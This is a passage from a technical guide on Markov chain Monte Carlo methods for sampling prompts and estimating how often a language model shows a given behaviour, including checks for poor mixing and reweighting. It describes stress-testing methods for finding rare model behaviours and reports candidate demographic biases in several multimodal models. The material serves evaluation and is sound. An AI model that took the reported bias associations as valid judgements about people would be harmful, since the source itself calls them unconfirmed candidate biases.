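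It is less clear whether sampling from the posterior caused the improvement. Textual Bayes took its ten answers from ten different prompts, while TextGrad took all ten from its final prompt. Repeating one prompt makes a model look more certain than it is, so a fairer comparison would have used ten prompts from different stages of a TextGrad run. Each chain also ran for only 20 or 60 steps, and Ross and colleagues suggest that the chain gains accuracy by acting as a randomised prompt optimiser.

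They also ran the algorithm on biographies. They had no correct answers for these, so they replaced the posterior with an average factuality score for the responses. An evaluator could use a behaviour score instead.

### LLM-MH and the missing ratio

Deng, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization*, leave the proposal ratio out. They want to train a model, the solver, on mathematics problems at the edge of its ability. Their sampling target is a tilted reference distribution over problems, with a reward in place of the behaviour score and β in place of the temperature T. Each round begins with 2,000 problems written by a frozen language model. Their sampler, LLM-MH, goes through all of them five times:

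1. The frozen model rewrites a problem using one of five operations, such as generalising it or asking for a different quantity.
2. The solver answers the new problem nine times. If a share a of the answers agree on the most common result, the reward is 1 − 2|a − ½|, which is highest when about half of them agree. (A penalty for near-duplicates also enters the reward.)
3. The program accepts the new problem with probability min(1, exp((new reward − old reward)/β)), with β = 0.1.

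The exact rule would multiply the exponential by [p(x')Q(x|x')] / [p(x)Q(x'|x)]. Deng and colleagues omit this factor because they can't compute it, and they call their rule approximate. They add that telling the rewriter to make reversible edits doesn't make its proposals symmetric. Symmetric proposals would cancel the Q terms but leave p(x')/p(x), so the rule would still not be exact.

The approximation did not obviously harm training. For a solver with 4 billion parameters, 69% of the problems fell in the desired range of difficulty, compared with 51% without rewriting. Lucky draws inflate the 69% somewhat, because the same nine answers determined both acceptance and this count. Average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks rose by 0.8 to 1.9 percentage points, depending on the solver.

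An evaluator who wants to measure a rate has to know which distribution the chain samples. Suppose there is a distribution μ with respect to which the rewriter is reversible, meaning that μ(x)Q(x'|x) = μ(x')Q(x|x') for every pair of prompts. If the program accepts on the scores alone, then

μ(x) · exp(s(x)/T) · Q(x'|x) · min(1, exp((s(x') − s(x))/T)) = μ(x)Q(x'|x) · min(exp(s(x)/T), exp(s(x')/T)).

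The right-hand side doesn't change when x and x' swap places, so detailed balance holds for μ(x) · exp(s(x)/T), and the chain samples μ tilted by the score. Leaving out the factor therefore replaces the reference distribution with μ, the distribution that the rewriter would produce in the long run if the program accepted every rewrite.

Suppose prompts fall into ten levels of length, each with 10% of the reference probability, and a rewriter is three times as likely to move a prompt up a level as to move it back down. Under μ, each level then has three times the weight of the one below, so the chain spends two thirds of its visits on the longest prompts even if all scores are equal. If the behaviour occurs on 1% of prompts at the first level, 2% at the second and so on up to 10%, its true rate is 5.5%, but the chain gives 9.5%.

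A low temperature doesn't solve the problem. At T = 0.1, tripling the weight has the same effect as raising the score by 0.11. Over nine steps this adds up to 0.99, about the full range of the reward in LLM-MH.

If the rewriter isn't reversible with respect to any distribution, the chain may still converge, but no simple formula gives its long-run distribution. Suppose the rewriter always turns prompt A into B, B into C and C into A, and the scores are 0, 1 and 2. With T = 1, the program always accepts the first two moves and accepts the third 13.5% of the time. The chain spends about 11% of its time at A, 11% at B and 79% at C, so it visits B no more often than A despite B's higher score. The rewriter alone would visit all three equally often, and weighting those equal shares by exp(score) should give 9%, 24% and 67%. The full Metropolis–Hastings rule would reject all these moves because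 the rewriter never proposes their reverses, so the chain would never move and the evaluator would notice the problem.

Omitting the proposal ratio matters most when the rewriter is good at improving prompts. Such a rewriter seldom turns a good prompt into a worse one, so Q(x|x') is tiny for the moves that raise the score, and the full rule would reject many of them. *Verbalized Particle Posterior* (2026), which samples verbal descriptions of patterns in data, uses a rewriter of this kind. The rewriter is given the errors that the current description makes on a batch of data, and the program accepts or rejects the revision using the likelihood ratio for that batch, without a proposal ratio. Nando Tezoh and colleagues keep the full ratio in BayesPrompt.

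An evaluator can test a rewriter without running the target model by accepting every proposal and comparing the resulting prompts with draws from the reference distribution. A mismatch in length or topic reveals a bias like the one above. A match is weaker evidence, because the rewriter that cycles through A, B and C would pass the test if the three had equal reference probabilities.

### Noisy scores

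LLM-MH estimates each reward from nine answers, so chance affects acceptance as well. If seven answers agree instead of eight, the reward rises by 0.22, and at β = 0.1 the problem's weight increases ninefold. The program stores the current problem's estimated reward, so if that estimate is too high by chance, it rejects most candidates until one gets a similarly high estimate, which may also be too high.

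These errors bias the chain toward prompts with erratic responses instead of averaging out. Even with the correct proposal ratio, a chain that stores each noisy score ŝ(x) will sample prompts in proportion to p(x) times the mean of exp(ŝ(x)/T), which is larger than exp(s(x)/T), where s(x) is the true score. If the noise is normal with standard deviation σ, the factor is exp(σ²/(2T²)). With σ = 0.2 and T = 0.1, this is about 7.4, so a prompt with erratic responses gets over seven times the weight of a prompt with the same true score and steady responses.

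Pseudo-marginal sampling lets the program use a noisy estimate ŵ(x) of a prompt's whole weight under the sampling target without changing the distribution the chain samples from. The estimate must never be negative, its average must equal the true weight (or a fixed multiple of it), and the program must keep it until the chain moves. This works because the pair (x, ŵ) can be treated as the state of the chain, with a target proportional to ŵ · g(ŵ|x), where g is the distribution of the estimate. Each proposal draws x' from Q and ŵ' from g, so g cancels from the acceptance ratio, which becomes ŵ'Q(x|x') / ŵQ(x'|x). Averaging ŵ over g gives a value proportional to the true weight of x, so the prompts follow the intended distribution exactly.

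Suppose the evaluator wants to sample prompts in proportion to p(x) · P(behaviour given x). The share of k responses that show the behaviour is an unbiased estimate of the elicitation probability, P(behaviour given x), even for k = 1. With a single response, the program rejects every candidate whose response doesn't show the behaviour and treats the others as if their elicitation probability were 1. Because the estimate is unbiased, the chain still samples prompts in the right proportions in the long run, although it may move slowly. To square the elicitation probability, the evaluator should multiply the shares from two separate sets of responses, because the square of one noisy share is too large on average.

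Textual Bayes doesn't meet the condition, because its estimate from one training question is unbiased for the logarithm of the likelihood but not for the likelihood itself. For example, prompt A might give the right answer with probability 0.5 on every question, while prompt B does so with probability 0.9 on half the questions and 0.1 on the other half. With the power of 10 used for AIME, A should get about 165 times as much weight as B. If the program stores its one-question estimates, B instead gets about 180 times as much weight as A, because 0.9¹⁰ is much larger than 0.5¹⁰.

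### Choices as an acceptance rule

A language model can also decide whether to accept a proposal. The idea comes from psychology, where Sanborn, Griffiths and Shiffrin (2010), in *Uncovering mental representations with Markov chain Monte Carlo*, had people make this decision. A participant sees two objects, the current state of the chain and a proposed variation, and picks the one that better fits a category. The chosen object becomes the next state.

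Let f(x) be how strongly the participant associates object x with the category. If people choose in proportion to f, they pick the proposed object x' with probability

A(x→x') = f(x') / (f(x) + f(x')).

This equals Barker's rule, an alternative to the Metropolis–Hastings acceptance probability that dates from 1965, for a sampling target π proportional to f. If proposals are symmetric, the flow from x to x' is proportional to

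f(x) · Q(x'|x) · f(x') / (f(x) + f(x')),

which stays the same when x and x' change places. Detailed balance holds, so the visited objects follow f divided by its total. Nobody has to know f or ask the participant for a number. Barker's rule accepts less often than Metropolis–Hastings, but never less than half as often.

For example, if f is three times as large for object A as for object B, the participant picks A 75% of the time. In a chain with only these two objects, A gets 75% of the visits.

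People sometimes choose more consistently than this. If they choose in proportion to f raised to a power γ, the same argument shows that the chain samples f^γ. With γ = 3, the ratio of 3 to 1 becomes 27 to 1. The peaks stay in the same places, but the sampled distribution is narrower than f. Sanborn and colleagues tested the method by teaching people how the heights of fish from a fish farm are distributed, then recovering that distribution from their choices. They then sampled what people think giraffes, horses, cats and dogs look like.

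### GPT-4 and the colour of chocolate

Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024), in *Recovering Mental Representations from Large Language Models with Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, appear to have been the first to put a language model in the participant's place. They studied the colours that GPT-4 associates with six objects, writing each colour as three numbers for hue, saturation and lightness. They compared four methods:

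- Direct prompting asks for the colour of the object.
- Direct sampling shows a random colour and asks whether it matches.
- The choice method shows the current and a proposed colour, in random order, and asks which matches better.
- Gibbs sampling hides one of the three numbers and asks GPT-4 to fill it in.

Zhu and colleagues ran each of the three sampling methods four times for 500 steps, then compared the results with colours that people had chosen in an earlier study. In the table, 0 means the two distributions are identical and 1 means they don't overlap.

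| Object | Direct prompting | Direct sampling | Choices | Gibbs sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chocolate | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Lemon | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Strawberry | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Grass | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Eggshell | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Lavender | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.97 |

The choice method produced the colours closest to people's for four of the six objects. But all the distances are large, partly because the comparison spreads 500 colours over 1,800 cells, so even two samples from the same distribution could overlap poorly. The comparison also measures closeness to people, while the method is supposed to recover GPT-4's own associations. If GPT-4 associates chocolate with different colours than people do, the most accurate method would score badly.

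### Faces, glasses and sliders

*Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, August 2026) is a follow-up that applies the method to images. It uses an image generator with ten sliders, each changing one feature, such as glasses or a smile. Each trial moves one slider to a random position and asks the model which of the two images better fits a word such as "trustworthy". Cherep et al. first considered letting the models set the sliders themselves, but the models moved them back and forth in tiny steps.

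The experiment tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL 235B on 23 words, with ten chains of 2,000 trials for each combination of model and word. Glasses were the feature most strongly associated with "intelligent", "hardworking" and "serious", and a smile with "fun" and "trustworthy". More troublingly, all four models favoured positions below the midpoint on a slider labelled "East Asian" for "attractive", "trustworthy", "intelligent" and "hardworking". Gemini 3 Flash also put a slider for masculine faces with receding hair at 0.87 out of 1 for "criminal", where 0.5 would mean no preference.

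Cherep and colleagues call these candidate biases. An automatic procedure named the sliders, so a label may not describe everything a slider changes. The results depend on both the generator and the model. They don't establish how often a model would treat real people differently, which would require a test on decisions such as screening job applicants.

When the models instead rated images or compared pairs from a fixed set, the measured preferences were weaker. Cherep and colleagues take this as a sign that direct questions miss part of the structure. They may be right, but the fixed-set methods treat each slider separately, and the pairwise method also assumes that preference rises or falls steadily along the slider. These methods could therefore miss a model's preference for a middle position, even if its answers reflected that preference.

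### Conditions on the choices

The sampler works only if the model's choices are stable, free of order effects and of the form that Barker's rule requires. Stability means that f stays the same throughout the run. The program should start a new conversation for each choice so that earlier trials don't influence it, and can repeat some pairs at the end of the run to check whether the choice rates have changed.

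Order effects are harder to handle. Zhu and colleagues and Cherep and colleagues both randomise the order of the options, which prevents a systematic advantage for the current or the proposed object but also dilutes the preferences. For example, if coming first multiplies an option's odds of being picked by four, randomising the order shrinks a true preference of 3 to 1 to about 2.1 to 1, and one of 9 to 1 to about 5 to 1.

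A safer procedure is to ask the model in both orders and move only if it picks the proposed object both times. If position multiplies the odds by a constant, the constant cancels in the ratio of forward to reverse move probabilities. With a true preference of 3 to 1, the move to the better object is accepted 39.6% of the time and the reverse move 4.4% of the time, a ratio of 9 to 1. The chain therefore samples in proportion to f², but requires twice as many calls.

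Any choice rate for a single pair fits Barker's rule for some ratio of f, so testing the rule requires several pairs. If the model prefers A to B by 2 to 1 and B to C by 3 to 1, it should prefer A to C by 6 to 1. If it doesn't, no single f explains its choices, and the chain may still converge, but to a distribution without a clear meaning. Cherep and colleagues make a weaker assumption. Because they change one slider at a time, they need this consistency only for images that differ in one feature.

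Language models may also choose far more consistently than people. If a model picks the better of two options 99.9% of the time, a preference of 3 to 1 becomes 999 to 1, and the chain hardly leaves the peak of the distribution. The sampling temperature affects this consistency, so the width of a recovered distribution depends partly on a setting the evaluator chose.

*Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs* (Choi, Gouk and Whitammer, 2026) introduces a way to accept proposed values in the right proportions using a model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt. The program draws an amount V between $0 and $100 at random and asks whether the model would bet $V that the proposed value is more plausible than the current one, for a payout of $100. A model that considers this 75% likely should accept every bet below $75, so the chain moves for 75% of the random draws of V.

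Tests of this method used known distributions, such as whole numbers from 0 to 99 with equal probability. An instruction-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters failed, apparently accepting and rejecting bets at random. A larger model that reasoned in writing did better, partly by calculating the correct odds. An evaluator should run a similar test before using the method on a question with no known answer.

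### Iterated learning

Iterated learning samples a model's prior beliefs by asking it for estimates instead of choices. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) applied it to GPT-4. In one task, the program states a man's age and asks how long he will live. It then draws a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan, and asks again. One chain began with a man of 20, for whom GPT-4 predicted a lifespan of 65 years. The next age was 51 and the prediction 78, then the age was 32 and the prediction 89.

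Let h be the estimate and d the information in the prompt. If the model draws its estimate from the posterior p(h|d) ∝ p(d|h)p(h), and the program draws new information from p(d|h), the two steps form a Gibbs sampler. Once h follows the prior p(h), the information follows p(d), and the next estimate has the distribution

Σ p(h'|d)p(d) = p(h'), summed over all d.

The estimates therefore continue to follow the prior, and the starting information matters less and less.

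Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains of 12 rounds for each task. For everyday quantities such as lifespans, film revenues and baking times, the most common values matched those from earlier experiments with people. For the reigns of pharaohs, GPT-4's answers were more realistic than people's. For events with no established answer, the median years were 2042 for superhuman AI, 2045 for zero carbon emissions and 2050 for a colony on Mars. If the method works, these years describe GPT-4's beliefs, which have no record of accuracy as forecasts.

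The method depends on the model drawing its estimate at random from the posterior. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) examines what happens when models decide deterministically instead. In the coin-flipping task, GPT-4 saw ten flips and estimated the probability of heads, and the program used this estimate to generate the next ten flips. The estimates piled up near 0 and 1, much as people's do. This suggests a prior belief that most coins are heavily biased, but only if GPT-4 sampled its estimates from the posterior.

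But a model with no such belief could produce the same pattern if it always reported the share of heads it had just seen. Once ten flips came up all heads or all tails, the chain would stay at 1 or 0 forever. About 60% of chains that start from a fair coin would be stuck there after 12 rounds. Showing the model the same ten flips many times would test whether its estimates vary like samples from a posterior.

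Another check is whether the recovered prior predicts new answers. Zhu and Griffiths tested this on judgements about whether a protein switches a gene on or off. For proteins that switch a gene on, predictions from the recovered prior correlated at 0.86 with GPT-4's answers, against 0.85 for a flat prior. For those that switch it off, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.72, although the flat prior had a slightly smaller typical error. The recovered prior therefore contains some real information, but the improvement is modest.

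An evaluator with access to a model's probabilities may not need a chain when the possible answers form a short list. In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) gave small open models random strings of letters and asked how far each string had been shifted along the alphabet. Random strings contain no evidence for any of the 26 answers, so a model's preferences among them must come from its prior. They estimated this prior from the log-probabilities of the answers, using a method that in this task is close to averaging the log-probabilities over many strings. All the models showed clear preferences, which differed from model to model. With real questions, the evaluator also has to specify how strongly each prompt supports each answer, and any mistake in those figures would look like a bias of the model.

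## Checking whether a chain has explored the prompts

A chain with a correct acceptance rule converges to its sampling target as the number of steps goes to infinity, but an evaluator who pays for every model call may stop after a few thousand. Karan, Chen and Du (2026) prove in *Finetuning with Sampling* that no step moves the distribution of the chain's current state further from the target, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. But this guarantee sets no minimum rate of progress, so a chain that hardly moved for a million steps would also satisfy it.

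### Two groups of prompts

Suppose the sampling target puts half its weight on cooking questions and half on software questions. At each step, the chain has a 1 in 10,000 chance of crossing from one group to the other. The behaviour occurs on 1% of the cooking prompts and 21% of the software prompts, so its true share under the sampling target is 11%.

A chain that starts with a cooking question has a probability of 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61 of staying among cooking prompts for all 5,000 steps. If it does, its trace (the plot of the score over time) looks steady, because the chain moves freely among those prompts. The evaluator then estimates a share of about 1% and cannot tell from the record that the chain missed the other half of the prompts.

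The usual precaution against a bad start is burn-in, which means discarding the initial stretch of the chain because it still depends on the first prompt. Dropping the first 10%, as Dorman and colleagues do, helps when a chain needs a few hundred steps to move away from an improbable text, but it doesn't help here. After t steps, the probability that the chain is in the cooking group is ½ + ½(1 − 2/10,000)ᵗ, which is still 68% at step 5,000 and takes almost 20,000 steps to fall to 51%.

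### Autocorrelation and effective sample size

Even after burn-in, neighbouring states of a chain resemble each other. The autocorrelation at lag t, written ρₜ, is the correlation between a quantity at one step and the same quantity t steps later. For a chain of N steps, the effective sample size is

N_eff = N / (1 + 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ρ₃ + …)).

If ρₜ = 0.9ᵗ, the denominator is 19, and 1,000 steps carry as much information about the average as 53 independent draws.

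In the two-group example, a quantity that is 1 for software prompts and 0 for cooking prompts has autocorrelation 0.9998ᵗ, so the denominator is about 10,000. A million steps therefore give an effective sample size of about 100, and the estimated share of software prompts has a standard error of 5 percentage points. Each effective sample takes about 10,000 model calls, so direct Monte Carlo would be better for many behaviours.

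The same million steps might contain 50,000 effective samples for estimating average prompt length, if length varies little between the groups, so each estimate needs its own effective sample size. *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization* (Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues, 2019) reports that effective sample size is often lower for the tails of a distribution than for the middle, and evaluators of rare behaviour usually care about the tails.

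The formula also needs the true autocorrelations, which the evaluator can only estimate from the record. When the chain has never left the cooking group, those estimates reflect only how quickly it moves among cooking prompts. If the estimated autocorrelations fade within about 20 steps, 5,000 steps will appear to contain several hundred effective samples. Vehtari and colleagues warn that a single chain can drastically overstate the effective sample size in this way.

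### Comparing chains from different starts

The standard remedy for this blindness is to run several chains from different starting prompts and compare them. Let W be the average variance within the chains, V the variance of the chains' averages, and N the number of steps per chain after burn-in. Then

R-hat = √((N − 1)/N + V/W).

If all chains sample the same distribution, V is small and R-hat is close to 1. Software usually splits each chain in half and treats the halves as separate chains, which also reveals a chain that is still drifting.

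Suppose two chains start in each group and none crosses. The score has a standard deviation of 1 within each group, and the group averages differ by 1. For the eight half-chains V is 0.29, so R-hat is 1.13. If the averages differ by only 0.5, it is 1.035, which would pass the traditional limit of 1.1. Vehtari and colleagues recommend a limit of 1.01, at least four chains, and a total effective sample size above 400. (Dorman and colleagues use a limit of 1.1, but their formula omits the square root, so it corresponds to about 1.05 here.)

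If all four chains start in the cooking group and none crosses, R-hat is 1.00. Four starts drawn at random from the sampling target would all land in the same group one time in eight, and ten starts one time in 512. If only 5% of random starts land in a region, it takes 59 chains to have a 95% chance that at least one starts there. Evaluators often start from a handful of similar seed prompts, which are much more likely than random starts to miss a region.

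R-hat can also miss a chain with the right average but too little spread, because it compares averages. Vehtari and colleagues simulated sets of four chains in which one had a third of the variance of the others, and the traditional R-hat stayed well below 1.1 throughout. To detect such differences, they propose computing R-hat a second time on the distances from the median. They also propose replacing the values with ranks, which copes with extreme values such as a few enormously long responses. R-hat is undefined if no chain has ever shown a yes-or-no behaviour, because V and W are then both zero.

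### Acceptance rates

An acceptance rate near 0 suggests that the edits are too large, or that the chain is at a prompt whose score few candidates can match. Dorman and colleagues saw the second problem in chains of responses. Under a strong bias, chains could stay at a single text with an extreme value because any change would probably make the value less extreme. A rate near 1 suggests that the edits are so small that they hardly affect the prompt's weight, or that the candidates are identical to the current prompt.

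Neither a high nor a low acceptance rate shows whether a chain has explored the prompts. A sampler that draws an entirely new prompt at each step and accepts 2% of them could collect about 100 unrelated prompts in 5,000 steps, while one that changes a single token at a time and accepts 90% of its proposals may spend all 5,000 steps on prompts about cooking. So the 2% acceptance rate in BayesPrompt doesn't by itself show that the chain mixed well or badly. An evaluator can tune the proposals to get a moderate rate, but should do so during burn-in and then fix them, because proposals that keep adapting to the chain's history can change the distribution being sampled.

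### Why text traps chains

Good prompts tend to be surrounded by bad ones. Changing "how do I boil an egg" into "where can I park a car" one word at a time means passing through sentences like "where do I boil an car". Detailed balance limits how often the chain can step from a good prompt to a bad one. The flow from a good prompt x to a bad prompt b equals the flow back, which can't exceed π(b), so the chance of stepping from x to b is at most π(b)/π(x). If every route out of a prompt leads through a single text with a ten-thousandth of its weight, the chain will leave at most once in 10,000 steps on average, which is the crossing rate in the two-group example.

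Sana, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models*, measured such traps. They had BERT repeatedly replace one random token of a text, in 30 chains of 10,000 steps, and looked for stretches in which the meaning barely changed. They found 17, lasting 671 steps on average. In the longest, the text remained a row of full stops for 4,950 steps. Another chain spent 650 steps on "it has been used as the theme song for jesus christ superstar". In 13 of the 17 traps, at least one token was not BERT's first choice for its position, but the surrounding words kept the meaning stable.

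These chains had no acceptance test and no behaviour score. A score that favours a few prompts would probably deepen the traps.

Sana and colleagues also ran pairs of chains from unrelated passages, arranged so that both chains picked the same token whenever possible, and recorded when the two texts became identical. At that point the texts no longer depend on where the chains started. Pairs generally did not become identical within 10,000 steps until the temperature of the token choices reached about 1.5 to 2, and longer texts needed higher temperatures. The researchers suspect that chains that mix this quickly spend most of their time in incoherent passages.

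A chain that has moved away from its seed hasn't necessarily explored the prompts well. In another of their experiments, 50 chains at temperature 1 largely lost their original topics within 10,000 steps. Yet the ten chains that started with food ended with an average politics score of 0.174, and two of them accounted for nearly 80% of the total. All ten had mostly left their starting topic, but their prompts still differed widely from chain to chain.

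Theory is little help in choosing the number of steps. Sana and colleagues prove that mixing is fast if the tokens influence one another weakly enough, but BERT meets their condition only above a temperature of about 10. Their lower bound for the longest trap is 0.014 steps, while the longest observed trap lasted 4,950. Karan and Du say the main practical drawback of these methods is that mixing time may be exponential, and they expect this problem to worsen with longer sequences.

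### Remedies and what they cost

**Block edits** replace several tokens at once, so the chain can skip a bad intermediate text. Larger blocks are less likely to fit, so acceptance falls. Regenerating everything after a random cut keeps the text fluent but seldom changes its beginning. Dorman and colleagues point out that only n/N of the proposals alter the nth of N tokens, so the fifth token of 100 changes in at most 5% of them. A cut that early also discards most of the text that produced the high score, so the chain will probably reject the result. Dorman and colleagues suggest using models that can fill in the middle of a text. Karan and Du instead build the text in stages, running a short chain at each length and starting the next chain from its result. This provides better starting points but doesn't guarantee that the final chain mixes.

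**Rewrites** can cross between groups in one step, but they require the proposal ratio, and their success depends on how well the rewriter matches the target. *Metropolis–Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition* (Kurennoy, Yarullin and Reid, 2026) analyses samplers that generate every candidate from scratch. In one of its examples, the proposer picks between two options with probabilities of 62.5% and 37.5%, where the target gives each 50%. This small error accumulates, so a text made of 100 such choices needs on the order of 25 candidates, and one made of 500 needs about ten million. No acceptance rule can avoid this requirement, because it can only choose among texts that the proposer has produced.

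Mixing in a few large moves is often enough. Suppose one step in 100 of the two-group chain proposes an entirely new prompt, and a tenth of these proposals cross to the other group and are accepted. The crossing rate then rises to about 1 in 900 steps, and a million steps give about 1,100 effective samples instead of 100.

**Parallel tempering** rescued Zhou and Ou's search for a line of poetry. For a reference distribution tilted by a score, chains at neighbouring temperatures T₁ and T₂ swap their prompts x₁ and x₂ with probability

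min(1, exp((1/T₁ − 1/T₂)(s(x₂) − s(x₁)))).

If the temperatures are 1 and 2 and the prompts score 5 and 3 respectively, the probability of a swap is e⁻¹ ≈ 37%. The program has already stored both scores, so a swap needs no model calls, but running four chains of equal length requires four times as many calls as running one.

Theodoropoulos, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply*, tested this on responses to reasoning problems, using powers of the model's distribution instead of temperatures. They advise spacing the chains so that all neighbouring pairs swap about equally often, because if one pair rarely swaps, texts rarely move between the parts of the ladder on either side of it. Under their simplest assumptions, a text in a ladder of four chains takes an average of 32 rounds of swaps to travel to the other end and back if 30% of swaps succeed, and 112 rounds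 if 10% do.

With Qwen3-8B, four coupled chains solved 58.4% of programming problems, against 54.9% for a single chain that generated the same number of tokens. On three other benchmarks, the coupled chains led by 1.0 to 3.0 points. They also beat four chains without swaps by 1.6 to 2.5 points on the three benchmarks where this was tested. The four coupled chains needed 3.7 times as much memory as one chain. These results suggest that swapping helps, but they only measure accuracy, and a sampler can find more correct answers without visiting texts in the right proportions.

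**Many dispersed starts** help to detect slow mixing but don't fix it. If no chain crosses between the groups, the evaluator's choice of starting points determines the share of samples from each group. In the example, starting half the chains with cooking and half with software gives the right answer only because the groups have equal weight. Each chain also needs its own burn-in of about 20,000 steps. Splitting a million steps among four chains uses about 80,000 on burn-in, while splitting them among 100 chains leaves each with 10,000 steps, too few to complete its burn-in.

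### Checks against known answers

Chains can agree with one another and still all sample from the wrong distribution. Theodoropoulos and colleagues found this problem in the early-stopping version of Karan and Du's sampler, which regenerates a text only up to its current length. This version can shorten a text but never lengthen it, so long texts gradually disappear. They demonstrate this with a model that has two tokens, one of which ends the text, and a limit of two tokens. The target gives one third of its weight to two-token texts. The correct sampler's error shrinks towards zero. The faulty sampler also moves closer to the target at first, but it ends up at a total variation distance of 0.5 from it, where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. R-hat would not detect this error, or the omission of the proposal ratio from a program, because in both cases every chain settles on the same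 wrong distribution.

The evaluator can catch these errors by enumerating a small prompt space. A template with three slots and ten fillers for each has 1,000 prompts. With greedy decoding, one call per prompt is enough to calculate the exact sampling target. If a group of prompts should get 30% of the visits, but gets 41% from a chain with an effective sample size of 100, the gap is 2.4 standard errors and the program probably has a bug.

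Kurennoy and colleagues did this for samplers that combine the probabilities of several models. In spaces of up to about a million texts, they calculated the sampler's exact output distribution after each step. The first accept-or-reject step removed 70% to 95% of the initial divergence on average, and the divergence fell most slowly where the models concentrated their probability on few tokens. For real language models, they restricted each position to the eight most probable tokens and looked at most four tokens ahead, leaving at most 4,096 continuations. Success in a small space mainly shows that the program is correct, because the full space may have barriers that the small one lacks.

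**Planted behaviours** test whether a chain explores the full space of prompts. Suppose prompts consist of ten independently drawn tokens, and each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a chosen marker. The evaluator wraps the target model in a program that returns a flagged response whenever the marker appears. The true rate of flagged responses is then 1 − 0.9999¹⁰, or about 0.1%. Planting several markers, including some in prompts very unlike the chain's starting prompts, shows which regions the chain misses. As the chain approaches a marker, the score should rise about as gradually as it does for the real behaviour, or the test will be too hard or too easy.

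These tests matter because a search can fail and still return an estimate. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* compares estimators on small models, for outputs with known probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. For the rarest outputs, methods that search over input tokens often find no triggering input and estimate the probability as exactly zero.

**Direct sampling** provides a third check. The chain's prompts should match independent draws from the reference distribution when the score is switched off. With the score on, the evaluator can compare the chain's estimate with the direct estimate for a milder version of the behaviour. If 10,000 direct draws give a rate of 1.0% and the chain gives 0.5%, each with a standard error of 0.1 points, the gap is about 3.5 times its standard error. Agreement at 1% doesn't show that an estimate of 1 in a million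 is accurate, because the rarer prompts may lie in regions that the chain never reached. Eshra and colleagues therefore limit their claims about accuracy to the range they checked against direct sampling.

### What to report

A reader can't judge a chain from its estimate alone. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), which uses chains to fit a statistical model rather than to sample prompts, sets a good example. It states that each fit used four chains with 6,000 burn-in steps and 4,000 retained steps, and that a fit had to reach an R-hat below 1.01 and an effective sample size of at least 100. For a prompt sampler, the entries might look like this (the figures are invented):

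| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Sampling target | p(x) · exp(s(x)/0.5), with p from a named language model |
| Proposals | 90% single-token replacements, 10% new endings, with the full proposal ratio |
| Starts | Eight independent draws from the reference distribution |
| Model calls | 200,000, or 25,000 per chain, with the first 5,000 of each discarded |
| Acceptance | 24% of replacements and 3% of new endings, counting only moves that changed the prompt |
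| Effective sample size | 520 for the average score, 90 for the share of prompts above the threshold |
| R-hat | 1.008 for the average score, 1.04 for the share above the threshold |
| Spread across chains | Share above the threshold from 4% to 31%, with an average of 15% |
| Known-answer checks | Exact and sampled shares in a space of 1,000 prompts, and rates for three planted markers |

With these figures, the average score is usable but the share above the threshold is not, and the evaluator should run the chains for longer or improve the proposals. More chains of the same length would reduce the random error, but Dorman and colleagues note that only longer chains also reduce the bias left by the starting prompts. When they doubled the length of their own chains, some of their estimates for the rarest responses changed by nearly as much as the estimates themselves.

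The spread also provides an error estimate that doesn't depend on autocorrelations. Dorman and colleagues resample whole chains with replacement 100 times, recompute the result each time, and use the range of the middle 94 or so as their interval. This works only if the evaluator keeps the chains that disagree. If the chain at 31% were dropped, the results in the table would agree much more closely, but the estimate would be worse.

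## Estimating how often a behaviour occurs by reweighting samples

A chain that passes all these checks can still fail to give the rate of a behaviour, because the share of visits that show the behaviour changes with the temperature. In the four-prompt example, prompt 4 has a reference probability of 5% but gets 18% of the visits at T = 2, 45% at T = 1 and 91% at T = 0.5.

Importance sampling removes this dependence by giving each sample a weight. Let f(x) be the elicitation probability of prompt x, and let q be the distribution the evaluator samples from. The rate under the reference distribution p is

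P = Σ p(x) · f(x) = Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · f(x).

The two sums are equal because q cancels, but the second is an average over prompts drawn from q. The evaluator can therefore draw N prompts from q, set yᵢ to 1 if the response to prompt xᵢ shows the behaviour and to 0 otherwise, and calculate

P̂ = (1/N) · Σ yᵢ · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

A prompt that is ten times as likely under q as under p gets a weight of one tenth. The estimate is right on average as long as q gives some probability to every prompt that can elicit the behaviour.

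For a tilted chain, q is the sampling target π(x) = p(x) · exp(s(x)/T)/Z, and the weight p(x)/π(x) simplifies to Z · exp(−s(x)/T). The reference probability has cancelled, but Z has not. Luckily, the same samples provide an estimate of Z, because the average of exp(−s(x)/T) under π is

Σ π(x) · exp(−s(x)/T) = Σ p(x)/Z = 1/Z.

Substituting this estimate gives the self-normalised form

P̂ = Σ yᵢ · exp(−s(xᵢ)/T) / Σ exp(−s(xᵢ)/T).

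The program has already stored the scores, so the reweighting needs no further model calls.

### The four prompts again

Suppose a chain at T = 1 visits the four prompts exactly in proportion to π for 1,000 steps.

| Prompt | Visits | Weight exp(−s) | Visits × weight | Estimated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 226 | 1 | 226 | 50% |
| 2 | 136 | 1 | 136 | 30% |
| 3 | 184 | 0.368 | 67.7 | 15% |
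| 4 | 454 | 0.0498 | 22.6 | 5% |

The weighted visits add up to 452.3, and dividing each by this total recovers the reference distribution. If only prompt 4 shows the behaviour, the estimated rate is 5%, not 45%.

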